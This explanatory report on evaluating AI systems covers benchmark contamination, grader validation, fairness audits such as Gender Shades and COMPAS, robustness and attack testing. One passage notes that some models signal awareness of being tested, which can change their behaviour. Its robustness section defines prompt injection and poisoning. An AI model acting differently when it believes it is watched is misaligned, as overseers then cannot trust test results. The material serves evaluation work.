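GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that Django added this parameter around version 4.1, which suggests that the model's training data included the release notes.

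OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's ID. This proves that the models had been exposed to some of the problems, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores. For scale, 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months.

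In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because, it said, gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It urged other developers to stop too. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, also had problems. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's automated review counted 200 broken tasks, and its human reviewers counted 249. Even on the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, while a score of 80.3% means passing 587, so at least 56 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. Some tests were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, so flaws in a benchmark can raise scores as well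 as lower them.

### NIST's draft practices

NIST is trying to make benchmark testing more consistent. On 30 January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for evaluating language models and agents. The draft's three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

Before running a benchmark, evaluators should write down what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures that ability directly or is only a proxy for it. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft describes automated benchmarks as best suited to structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time. They are less suitable for subjective tasks or those that involve people. A hospital could use such a benchmark to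 test what a chatbot knows about sepsis, but not to learn what nurses would do with its advice.

The second part covers the test procedure. Evaluators should make results comparable across models, keep conditions close to real use, control costs and bring out each model's best performance. These aims can conflict, since a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. The draft also treats whether to allow internet access as an important decision, because a model that can search the web may find the answers there. When reporting results, evaluators should share the details of the test and claim no more than the benchmark supports.

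There was no sign of a final version of AI 800-2 in early December 2026. *Best Practice* (2026), a July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2 but still links to the initial draft. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. In November, NIST opened comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about a different kind of evaluation.

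The Network's guide warns that evaluators can spoil a test by adjusting prompts on the same questions they later use for the final score. It suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping the rest unseen until the end. On a 500-question benchmark, however, this would leave roughly 125 questions for the final score, which doubles the margin of error compared with scoring all 500.

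During testing, the output of some 2026 models includes statements that they may be in a test. The Network warns that such awareness can change a model's behaviour, making it harder to predict from test results how the model will behave in use. A model may also detect cues that it is being tested without its output showing this.

### Checking an automated grader

Exact matching works for a number but not for a paragraph of advice, which can be correctly worded in many ways. Human experts can mark such answers, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators often give a language model a marking scheme and have it grade them. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17% of benchmarks used a language model as a grader.

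The Network's guide tells evaluators to compare the grader's marks with people's marks on a representative sample. For example, if a test produces 2,000 answers, experts could mark a random 200 of them without seeing the grader's marks.

| | Grader: right | Grader: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: right | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Experts: wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The grader and the experts agree on 176 answers, or 88%, but a grader that passed everything would agree with the experts 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is what two graders would reach if they gave out the same proportions of marks at random. Chance agreement here is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16, or about 70%, so kappa is 0.59, compared with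 zero for the grader that passes everything.

The table also shows that the grader passes 16 of the 40 wrong answers, which would be a serious problem if the answers were medical advice. Overall, it marks 84% of the answers right, while the experts mark 80% right. If it marked 85% of all 2,000 answers right, a simple correction would subtract the four extra points and report 81%. Prediction-powered inference, a technique the Network suggests, builds on this idea and accounts for the uncertainty in the correction. With only 200 expert marks, that uncertainty is nearly plus or minus five points.

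Experts also disagree with each other, so it helps to have two of them mark the same answers. If the grader matches one expert about as often as the other expert does, little more can be expected of it. If the experts rarely agree, the marking scheme or the concept needs work first. A grader with good average agreement can still have a bias, such as giving higher marks to longer answers, that helps some models more than others. Keller and colleagues still count the validation of these graders among the field's open questions.

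### Ranking models with a flawed benchmark

Developers often use benchmarks to compare models, and a flawed benchmark can still rank them correctly. If 82 of a test's 500 problems are impossible, a model that solves 90% of the other problems scores 75.2%, and one that solves 85% of them scores 71.1%. Both scores are too low, but the order is correct.

Contamination is more dangerous to a ranking because it may not affect all models equally. If the weaker model had seen the fixes for 31 of the impossible problems, it would score 77.3% and come out ahead. A ranking is therefore more trustworthy when the gap is large and several independently written benchmarks give the same order. It is least trustworthy near the top of an old benchmark, where the best models have solved most of the sound problems and the flawed problems may decide the order.

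Even a correct ranking doesn't show that the best model is good enough to use, and it applies only to what the test items measure. If a sepsis benchmark's labels recorded who received antibiotics instead of who had sepsis, the top-ranked alert would be the one that best predicted doctors' prescriptions. If an alert caught sepsis cases that doctors had missed, the benchmark would count each one as a false alarm.

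## Results broken down by group

Premise 5 is that the average holds for every group of people. An evaluator can check this by scoring the system separately for each group, which Barocas, Krones and colleagues call disaggregated evaluation in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021). They consider it simple in concept, but point out that the evaluator's design choices affect the results. The most obvious choices are which groups and which rates to compare.

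Suppose the seller's 10,000 patients belong to two groups. Those in group A speak the hospital's main language and those in group B don't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Developed sepsis | 160 | 40 |
| Cases found | 120 | 20 |
| False alarms | 290 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 29% | 22% |

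The alert is almost equally accurate for both groups, but it finds three-quarters of the cases in group A and only half of those in group B. The difference barely affects accuracy because the 20 cases that the alert misses in group B are just 1% of the group's patients.

Sensitivity matters to patients who are developing sepsis, the false-positive rate to patients who aren't, and the positive predictive value to the nurse who has to decide whether to respond to an alert. If the system displays a risk score, the evaluator should also check its calibration in each group. Evaluators can also compare how often the system selects people from each group, whether or not it is right, as New York City's bias audits of hiring software do.

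The hospital can make such a table only if it knows who belongs to which group. That information is often sensitive, and the EU AI Act has a special rule on using it to detect bias.

### Small groups

Group B's sensitivity is based on only 40 patients. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 65%, compared with 68% to 81% for group A. These are Wilson intervals, which are more reliable for small samples than the simple formula in the section on accuracy. The 25-point gap between the groups is probably not due to chance, but its size is very uncertain, with a margin of error of plus or minus 17 points. To reduce group B's margin of error to 5 points, the hospital would need about 385 sepsis cases from that group. At a 2% rate of sepsis, it would need the records of more than 19,000 group B patients to find that many.

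Because groups overlap, the alert might do reasonably well for women as a whole and for group B as a whole, yet fail older women in group B. Dividing group B by sex and into three age bands gives six subgroups, with fewer than seven cases each on average. If the alert found 3 out of 6 cases in one of them, the interval would run from 19% to 81%, too wide to be of much use to the hospital.

Looking at many subgroups also produces false discoveries. If the alert worked equally well for everyone, a hospital making 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, lowering the limit for each gap to 0.25%. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between groups A and B roughly 0.3% of the time. That is strong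 evidence if the hospital planned only this comparison, but borderline if it picked the most striking of 20. The stricter limit also makes it easier to miss a real gap, especially in a small group.

Pooled estimates move each group's result towards the overall average, and move it further when the group has few cases. The weight on the group's own result is τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ is the typical variation in true sensitivity between groups and s is the standard error of the group's result. Suppose τ is 10 points. Group B's standard error is 7.9 points, so its own result of 50% gets a weight of 62% and the overall average of 70% gets a weight of 38%, which gives a pooled estimate of 58%. Group A's estimate moves by only half a point.

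Across many groups, pooled estimates tend to be closer to the truth than raw ones. But if a small group really gets much worse results than the others, pooling makes its figure look better than it should, so the hospital should also ask for the raw counts.

### Face recognition

In the best-known disaggregated evaluation, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies a person's sex from a photograph. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to balance sexes and skin tones. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types for the portraits. By contrast, about 80% of the people in one existing benchmark and 86% in another had lighter skin.

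| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper labels these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but its totals only add up if they are the share of each group misclassified.)

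Checking one characteristic at a time would have understated the problem. Microsoft's product misclassified 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women. The portraits from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution than the European ones, which might have caused the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which had comparable resolution and included people with lighter and darker skin. The gap remained, and all of Microsoft's errors in that set were on darker-skinned women.

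Those products classified single faces, whereas face recognition software compares photographs to judge whether they show the same person. People often cited *Gender Shades* as evidence about recognition, so Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) at NIST measured the equivalent effects in recognition algorithms in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

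In face recognition, a false positive links two different people, and a false negative fails to link two photographs of the same person. Grother and colleagues found that false-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and false-negative rates usually by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people, and least common for East Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China, however, had low false-positive rates for East Asian faces. A few very accurate search algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives between groups.

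The team also criticised the common practice in academic studies of comparing groups' false-negative rates after fixing the false-positive rate. Real systems usually apply one threshold to everybody, so this method hides the differences in false positives that people would experience.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives more recent examples. In the test it describes, algorithms search a gallery of about 350,000 people for matches to visa-style photographs of people from eight groups, defined by sex and region of birth. NIST highlights false-positive rates about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women as for East European women. It also highlights an algorithm whose false-positive rate for every group was at most three times its rate for East European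 women.

Part of the 200-fold difference comes from the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 East European women. If most false matches are with someone from the same group, this imbalance would explain a factor of about 3.4. The gallery has even fewer West African women (10,675), so their 19-fold difference would probably be larger in a balanced gallery. NIST warns that the figures don't carry over to other galleries.

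Comparing photographs in pairs avoids this complication. *Face Recognition*, a June talk by Grother (2026), gave results for one algorithm and men aged 20 to 35. At the same threshold, the algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana.

How much such a gap matters depends on how the system is used. After a false negative on a phone's lock screen, the owner just has to try again. A false positive in a police search can put an innocent person under suspicion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that, as of March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US had been linked to misidentification by face recognition.

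### Why fair rates can conflict

The two groups of hospital patients have the same rate of sepsis, so a better alert could in principle give them equal results on every measure. This is generally impossible when groups have different base rates (shares of true cases).

The reason is simple algebra. Take N people, of whom a share p are true cases. The system finds TPR × pN of them, where TPR is its sensitivity. If a share PPV of the people it flags are true cases, it raises (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every case it finds. Multiplying these gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − p)N non-cases gives the false-positive rate:

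FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same sensitivity and positive predictive value but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. The only useful exception is a system that produces no false positives.

Suppose 2% of patients on one ward and 10% on another develop sepsis, and the alert has a sensitivity of 70% and a positive predictive value of 28% on both. Its false-positive rate is then 3.7% on the first ward and 20% on the second. The hospital could require a rate of 3.7% on both wards at the same sensitivity. The positive predictive value would then be 68% on the second ward, as in the section on accuracy, but still 28% on the first, so a patient with an alert would probably have sepsis only on the second ward.

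This conflict was central to the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. For *Machine Bias* (2016), journalists at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had a new offence on record within two years. Among defendants with no new offence, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those with a new offence, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

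Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score predicted about equally well for both races. Of the defendants it rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new offence on record. Both sides' figures were correct. Recorded reoffending rates were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with similar predictive values for both groups could have equal false-positive rates only if it flagged a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

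The argument for Northpointe's position is that a judge needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant. If "high risk" meant a 60% chance of reoffending for one race and 45% for another, the judge would be treating people with equal risks differently. ProPublica's argument is about the defendants who did not reoffend, who could lose their liberty because of a wrong label. Black defendants among them were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high risk, even though the label is right equally often for both races.

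The equation doesn't determine which of these matters more. It also takes the base rates as given, which weakens Northpointe's defence because the data record arrests and charges, not crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the score could predict arrests equally well for both races without predicting crimes equally well.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

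Amsterdam tried to deal with these problems before using a model. The city gave journalists its code and ran their tests on its confidential data, so the attempt is unusually well documented. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the attempt, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistics.

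The model, called Smart Check, used 15 characteristics of welfare applicants to decide whose applications deserved investigation. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and left out sex, nationality and age. Leaving these out doesn't prevent bias, because the remaining characteristics can be correlated with them.

Investigations are stressful, and the city wanted needless ones to fall evenly across groups, so it measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. In the first test, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, and it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

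Other measures of the same model gave different results. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model flagged 43.9% of non-Dutch people and 25.9% of Dutch people. But when it flagged someone, it was wrong more often about Dutch people (39.6%) than about non-Dutch people (33.3%). These rates imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the test and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation, so the conflict between the two error rates resembles the one over COMPAS.

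Under the equation, groups cannot all have equal sensitivity, predictive value and false-positive rates at once, but a more accurate model can narrow all three gaps. The equation therefore doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that reducing the gap in false-positive rates will invariably widen another gap.

The team corrected the bias by changing how much weight each past case had in training. It gave cases that had deserved investigation more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less otherwise, and did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, although the gap between parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that the model might still discriminate against women with a migration background,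 even if it was fair to migrants overall.

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more applications than the city intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

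Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The threshold for flagging applicants was probably too low, because more than half the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. That could explain why the model flagged too many applicants, but not why it flagged the ones it did. Some of the gap may have been due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 11% of women and 9% of men, women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the difference would be 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

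The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. Its manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, and the official in charge of social affairs said he would have found such bias very difficult to justify. Team members had wanted about another year to improve the model. Stopping was reasonable because the model had also failed at its main task, but the city went back to caseworkers whose biases it had measured and not corrected. On its *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city lists the model as out of use but still claims that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff.

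### What causes a gap

A gap in results doesn't show that the model is at fault. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model, tested on representative data, will generally perform differently for groups whose circumstances differ. The sepsis alert might simply find some cases harder than others:

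| Cases found | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signs in the record | 112 of 140 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Faint signs in the record | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| All cases | 120 of 160 (75%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The alert now does equally well for both groups on each kind of case, and the whole gap comes from group B's larger share of faint cases. Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation to check for this. The evaluator reweights the whole population to have the same mix of cases as one group, then compares the result with that group's own. With group B's mix, a quarter of the cases would be clear and three-quarters faint, so the expected sensitivity is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40%, or 50%, the same as group B's result.

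They also tried the method on US census data. Differences in recorded characteristics other than race and ethnicity explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 than when it predicted whether they had public health insurance. In the insurance task, giving the model people's race and ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other characteristics didn't predict insurance in the same way for every group.

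A controlled evaluation can also hide a model's faults. The alert may do poorly on faint cases because the seller's training data contained too few of them, and the table would not show this. The mix of cases may also depend on how the hospital cares for its patients. Patients who can't describe their symptoms to the staff may get fewer early blood tests, which would leave fainter signs in their records. The hospital could fix that without changing the model.

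Missing data can hide a gap altogether. If another 20 patients in group B had undiagnosed sepsis and the alert didn't flag them, the seller's records would count them as true negatives, but the alert's true sensitivity for the group would be 20 out of 60, or 33%. Pfohl and colleagues point out that no analysis of the recorded data can detect this kind of error without outside knowledge of how it arose. Equal results for two groups are therefore weak evidence of equal performance when the records are biased.

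The right remedy for a difference in error rates between groups depends on its cause. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives in face recognition depend strongly on photo quality, and poor lighting can raise them for dark-skinned people, so better lighting would help. False positives occur even in excellent photographs. One possible cause is that the training data contained too few people from the group, which better lighting or a better camera would not fix.

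### Systems that write free text

An evaluator has to decide what to count in a chatbot's prose answers before calculating its sensitivity or false-positive rate. To test a chatbot that advises patients about their symptoms, the hospital could record whether each reply tells the patient to seek urgent help, then compare this with what doctors would advise. With enough real questions from each group, it could calculate the same rates as for the alert.

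Real questions differ between groups in many ways, so evaluators also use matched prompts, which are identical except for a detail such as a name, a stated sex or a dialect. Suppose the hospital sends 1,000 descriptions of symptoms twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. In 60 pairs the chatbot recommends urgent help only for the man, and in 30 only for the woman. Its rate of recommending urgent help is therefore 3 percentage points higher for men, plus or minus 1.9 points.

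A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the 90 pairs with different advice are not all evidence of bias. If repeating the prompts with the same names changed the advice in 80 cases out of 1,000, most of the 90 would be ordinary variation. The evidence of bias is that the changes favour men by two to one. Even a real difference may be correct, because some symptoms mean different things in men and women. Doctors have to judge which differences are justified.

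Another method is to ask questions about a short passage that doesn't contain the answers. In BBQ, a benchmark by Parrish and colleagues (2022), a passage might mention two people, and the question might ask which of them did something wrong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. Evaluators count how often the model instead names the person who fits a stereotype.

If a language model grades the replies, experts should check its grades separately for each group, because it might, for example, give lower grades to replies written in a dialect.

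## Performance under changed inputs, attack and repetition

Premise 6, that conditions in use stay as they were in the test, rarely holds. An evaluator can learn how much this matters by changing the conditions on purpose. Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when conditions vary or when somebody is trying to make it fail. Like "96% accurate", the word "robust" on a brochure is incomplete, because the buyer also needs to know what changed during the test. There are four kinds of change, and each needs a different experiment.

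| Type of test | What varies | What stays fixed | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural variation | Accidental changes to the input, such as noise, missing values or different wording | The cases, their correct answers and the model | Average error over a list of changes |
| Distribution shift | The source of the cases, such as a new hospital or a later year | The task and the model | Results on the new source next to those on the old one |
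| Repetition and load | The run, or the number of people using the system at once | The input, the model and its settings | How often repeated runs all succeed, and how long they take |
| Deliberate attack | Inputs that somebody chooses in order to cause a failure | The model and the limits on the attacker | Worst-case error within those limits |

Researchers disagree about what counts as robustness. In the NIST guide *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use the word for withstanding attacks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use it for coping with accidental changes and leave attacks out. A product could therefore be robust in one sense but not the other.

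### Noise, faults and rewording

To test for natural variation, an evaluator damages copies of the test cases in standard ways and scores the model again. If E(c) is the error rate on the copies with change c, and there are m changes, then:

average error = [E(c₁) + E(c₂) + … + E(cₘ)] / m

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) established this design with ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of a large collection of photographs. The paper compared AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with the much more accurate ResNet models from a few years later. Corruption increased the error of both by about the same amount.

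An average robustness score covers only the types of change tested. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C includes three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, but no rotated, shifted or partly hidden objects. A model could score well on ImageNet-C and still fail when the camera is tilted.

The hospital could use the same design on the 200 patients who developed sepsis, by damaging copies of their records:

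| Fault in the records | Cases missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30% |
| Readings rounded | 64 | 32% |
| Some vital signs missing | 68 | 34% |
| Entries duplicated | 80 | 40% |
| Lab results two hours late | 108 | 54% |

The alert misses an average of 40% of cases across the four faults, but more than half when lab results are late. The average also gives every fault the same weight. Weighting each fault by how often it occurs gives a more useful figure, but the hospital has to know how common each fault is in its own records. For example, if lab results are late for half of this hospital's patients and its records are otherwise in good order, it should expect the alert to miss 42% of cases.

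People often word the same request to a language model differently. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench that had no known grading errors. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction. They measured prompt robustness as the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1.

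Performance on paraphrased instructions varied considerably between models, and the latest models were generally only modestly better. In a separate test, Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and most models did nearly as well as before. The researchers call this pattern counterintuitive. One possible explanation is that a broken tool usually returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, whereas an agent gets no such message when it misreads an instruction.

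The ratio of the two scores can also hide instability. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks with the original wording and 80 with a paraphrase, but 20 tasks change from pass to fail and another 20 from fail to pass. The ratio is 1, although 40 results changed. An evaluator should therefore also report how many individual results changed.

### New places and new data

An evaluator can edit a file to simulate delayed lab results, but can't simulate every difference between two hospitals. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) therefore collects datasets in which real shifts occurred. Developers train a model on data from some places or periods, and evaluators test it on data from others. The collection includes the breast-tissue images in Miller and colleagues' study.

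A lower score on new data doesn't prove that the shift harmed the model, because the new cases may be harder. Suppose the sepsis alert's sensitivity is 70% in the seller's test and 55% at a new hospital. If a similar model trained on the new hospital's own records reaches only 58% there, most of the drop probably comes from harder cases. If that model reaches 72%, the alert has probably learned something that doesn't carry over to the new hospital, and retraining could help.

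Testing at only a few places also limits how precisely a test can predict performance at a new one. Suppose the seller tests the alert at five new hospitals and finds sensitivities of 68%, 66%, 64%, 59% and 43%. The average is 60%, but a 95% prediction interval for a sixth hospital runs from about 29% to 91%, assuming sensitivities are normally distributed. Adding thousands of patients at the same five hospitals would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only five hospitals.

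For agents, a shift may be a change in the tools they use, such as when a company moves to a new database. Rabanser and colleagues simulated such changes by renaming fields and altering date and response formats. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy, but the team warns that these are only a few of the changes agents face in practice. Performance can fall further on real new data, as Amsterdam found when it used its welfare model on new applications.

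### Eight successes in a row

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at every task and its runs are independent, its chance of succeeding at a task in all of eight runs is only 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in those eight runs is more than 99.99%. Evaluators call the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all k runs pass^k, and the share on which it succeeds at least once pass@k. Pass@k is relevant only if someone can identify a successful run.

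Pass^8 depends heavily on whether repeated attempts at the same task fail independently. Suppose a second agent always succeeds on nine-tenths of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Its accuracy is also 90%, but so is its pass^8. Staff would probably prefer it, because they can learn which tasks not to give it. On eight different tasks drawn at random, however, each agent has the same 43% chance of completing all eight.

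Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of consistency by running each task five times. If p̂ is the share of runs that succeed, the task's consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and the score approaches 0 as successes and failures become equally common. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect score, so the measure only makes sense alongside accuracy. Using only five runs also makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on every task should score 0, but it would score 0.2 on average.

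Even so, all 15 models scored low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task. The agents tended to choose similar actions across runs, but in a different order.

The team also combined consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success) into an overall score. This score rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy improved much more. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration, however, improved noticeably. The team left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action. Recent models broke the rules of the customer service tasks less often than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

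These results come from two benchmarks, each run with only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are a generation behind the best ones available now. The study is good evidence that accuracy can rise without much gain in reliability, but weaker evidence about how reliable today's agents are.

Some of the variation between runs comes from the computers running the models. Rabanser and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero wherever they could, and the results still varied. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can change with the number of requests a server processes together, which depends on how many people are using the service. A tiny difference in a calculation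 can change one word of an answer, and the words after it may then change too.

Heavy load can also make a system slow. To test for this, the evaluator sends the same cases at increasing rates and reports the errors and delays at each rate. If a morning rush of lab results made 14 of the sepsis alert's 140 correct warnings arrive too late to help, its useful sensitivity would fall from 70% to 63%, even though the model's predictions would be the same.

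### Why passing a list of attacks proves little

An average error rate is of little use when somebody chooses the inputs in order to cause a failure. Against an attacker, the evaluator needs the worst-case error. This counts a case as an error if any allowed change makes the model get it wrong:

worst-case error = (1/n) × Σᵢ max e(xᵢ, δ), taking the maximum over every change δ in the allowed set Δ

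Here n is the number of cases, and e(xᵢ, δ) is 1 if the model gets case i wrong after change δ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the allowed changes are the four faults in the hospital's records. Late lab results alone make the alert miss 108 patients, and the other faults make it miss some others. If there are 124 patients whom the alert misses under at least one fault, the worst-case error is 62%, compared with an average of 40%. An attacker could reach 62% by choosing the most damaging fault for each patient.

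Real attackers usually have far more than four options, and no evaluator can try them all, so the measured error rate is a lower limit on the worst-case error rate. Suppose testers send a chatbot 1,000 forbidden requests and it refuses every one. If each request had a 0.1% chance of getting through, this result would still occur 37% of the time. An attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

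That calculation favours the defender because it leaves out what an attacker learns from failure. Real attackers adapt by studying the defence and looking for whatever its designers overlooked. A developer who knows which attacks are on a fixed list can also fix those weaknesses and leave the rest. Passing the list is therefore weak evidence of security, and it gets weaker as the list becomes better known.

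In a better test, skilled testers receive a full description of the defence and design new attacks against it. The evaluator should report what the testers knew, what they could change, how long they worked and how often they succeeded. If a capable team with full access fails after a month, the result is useful but doesn't prove that nobody else could succeed.

Tests for accidental changes to inputs cannot replace tests for deliberate attacks. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* describes earlier work proving that a network can resist random noise and remain vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that a defence that attackers could already bypass gave substantial protection against common perturbations.

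NIST has a standard vocabulary for describing attacks. A draft of the new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and is open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST says the new edition concentrates on agents and indexes attacks on them separately.

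The 2025 edition defines many of the terms evaluators already use. Evasion means altering the input to a working model so that it makes a mistake, and poisoning means tampering with a model or its training data. Prompt injection uses text to make a language model depart from its instructions. The injection is indirect when that text is in a document or web page the model reads. An attacker may aim to make a system unavailable, corrupt its results, misuse its abilities or extract private information. Extraction of private information requires separate privacy tests.

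These terms help turn "secure against attack" into a testable claim. The seller of the sepsis alert might claim that an outsider who can alter incoming readings, but doesn't know how the model works, can suppress at most 2% of the alert's correct warnings. That claim doesn't cover an employee who can change the training data, so the hospital would need separate evidence for that case.

### What a certificate guarantees

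Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved such a guarantee for randomized smoothing, which can turn any classifier that performs well under random noise into a certifiably robust one.

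The software makes many copies of an input and adds random noise from a normal distribution to each. It then classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common answer and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer can't change as long as the change to the input is smaller than:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

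Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

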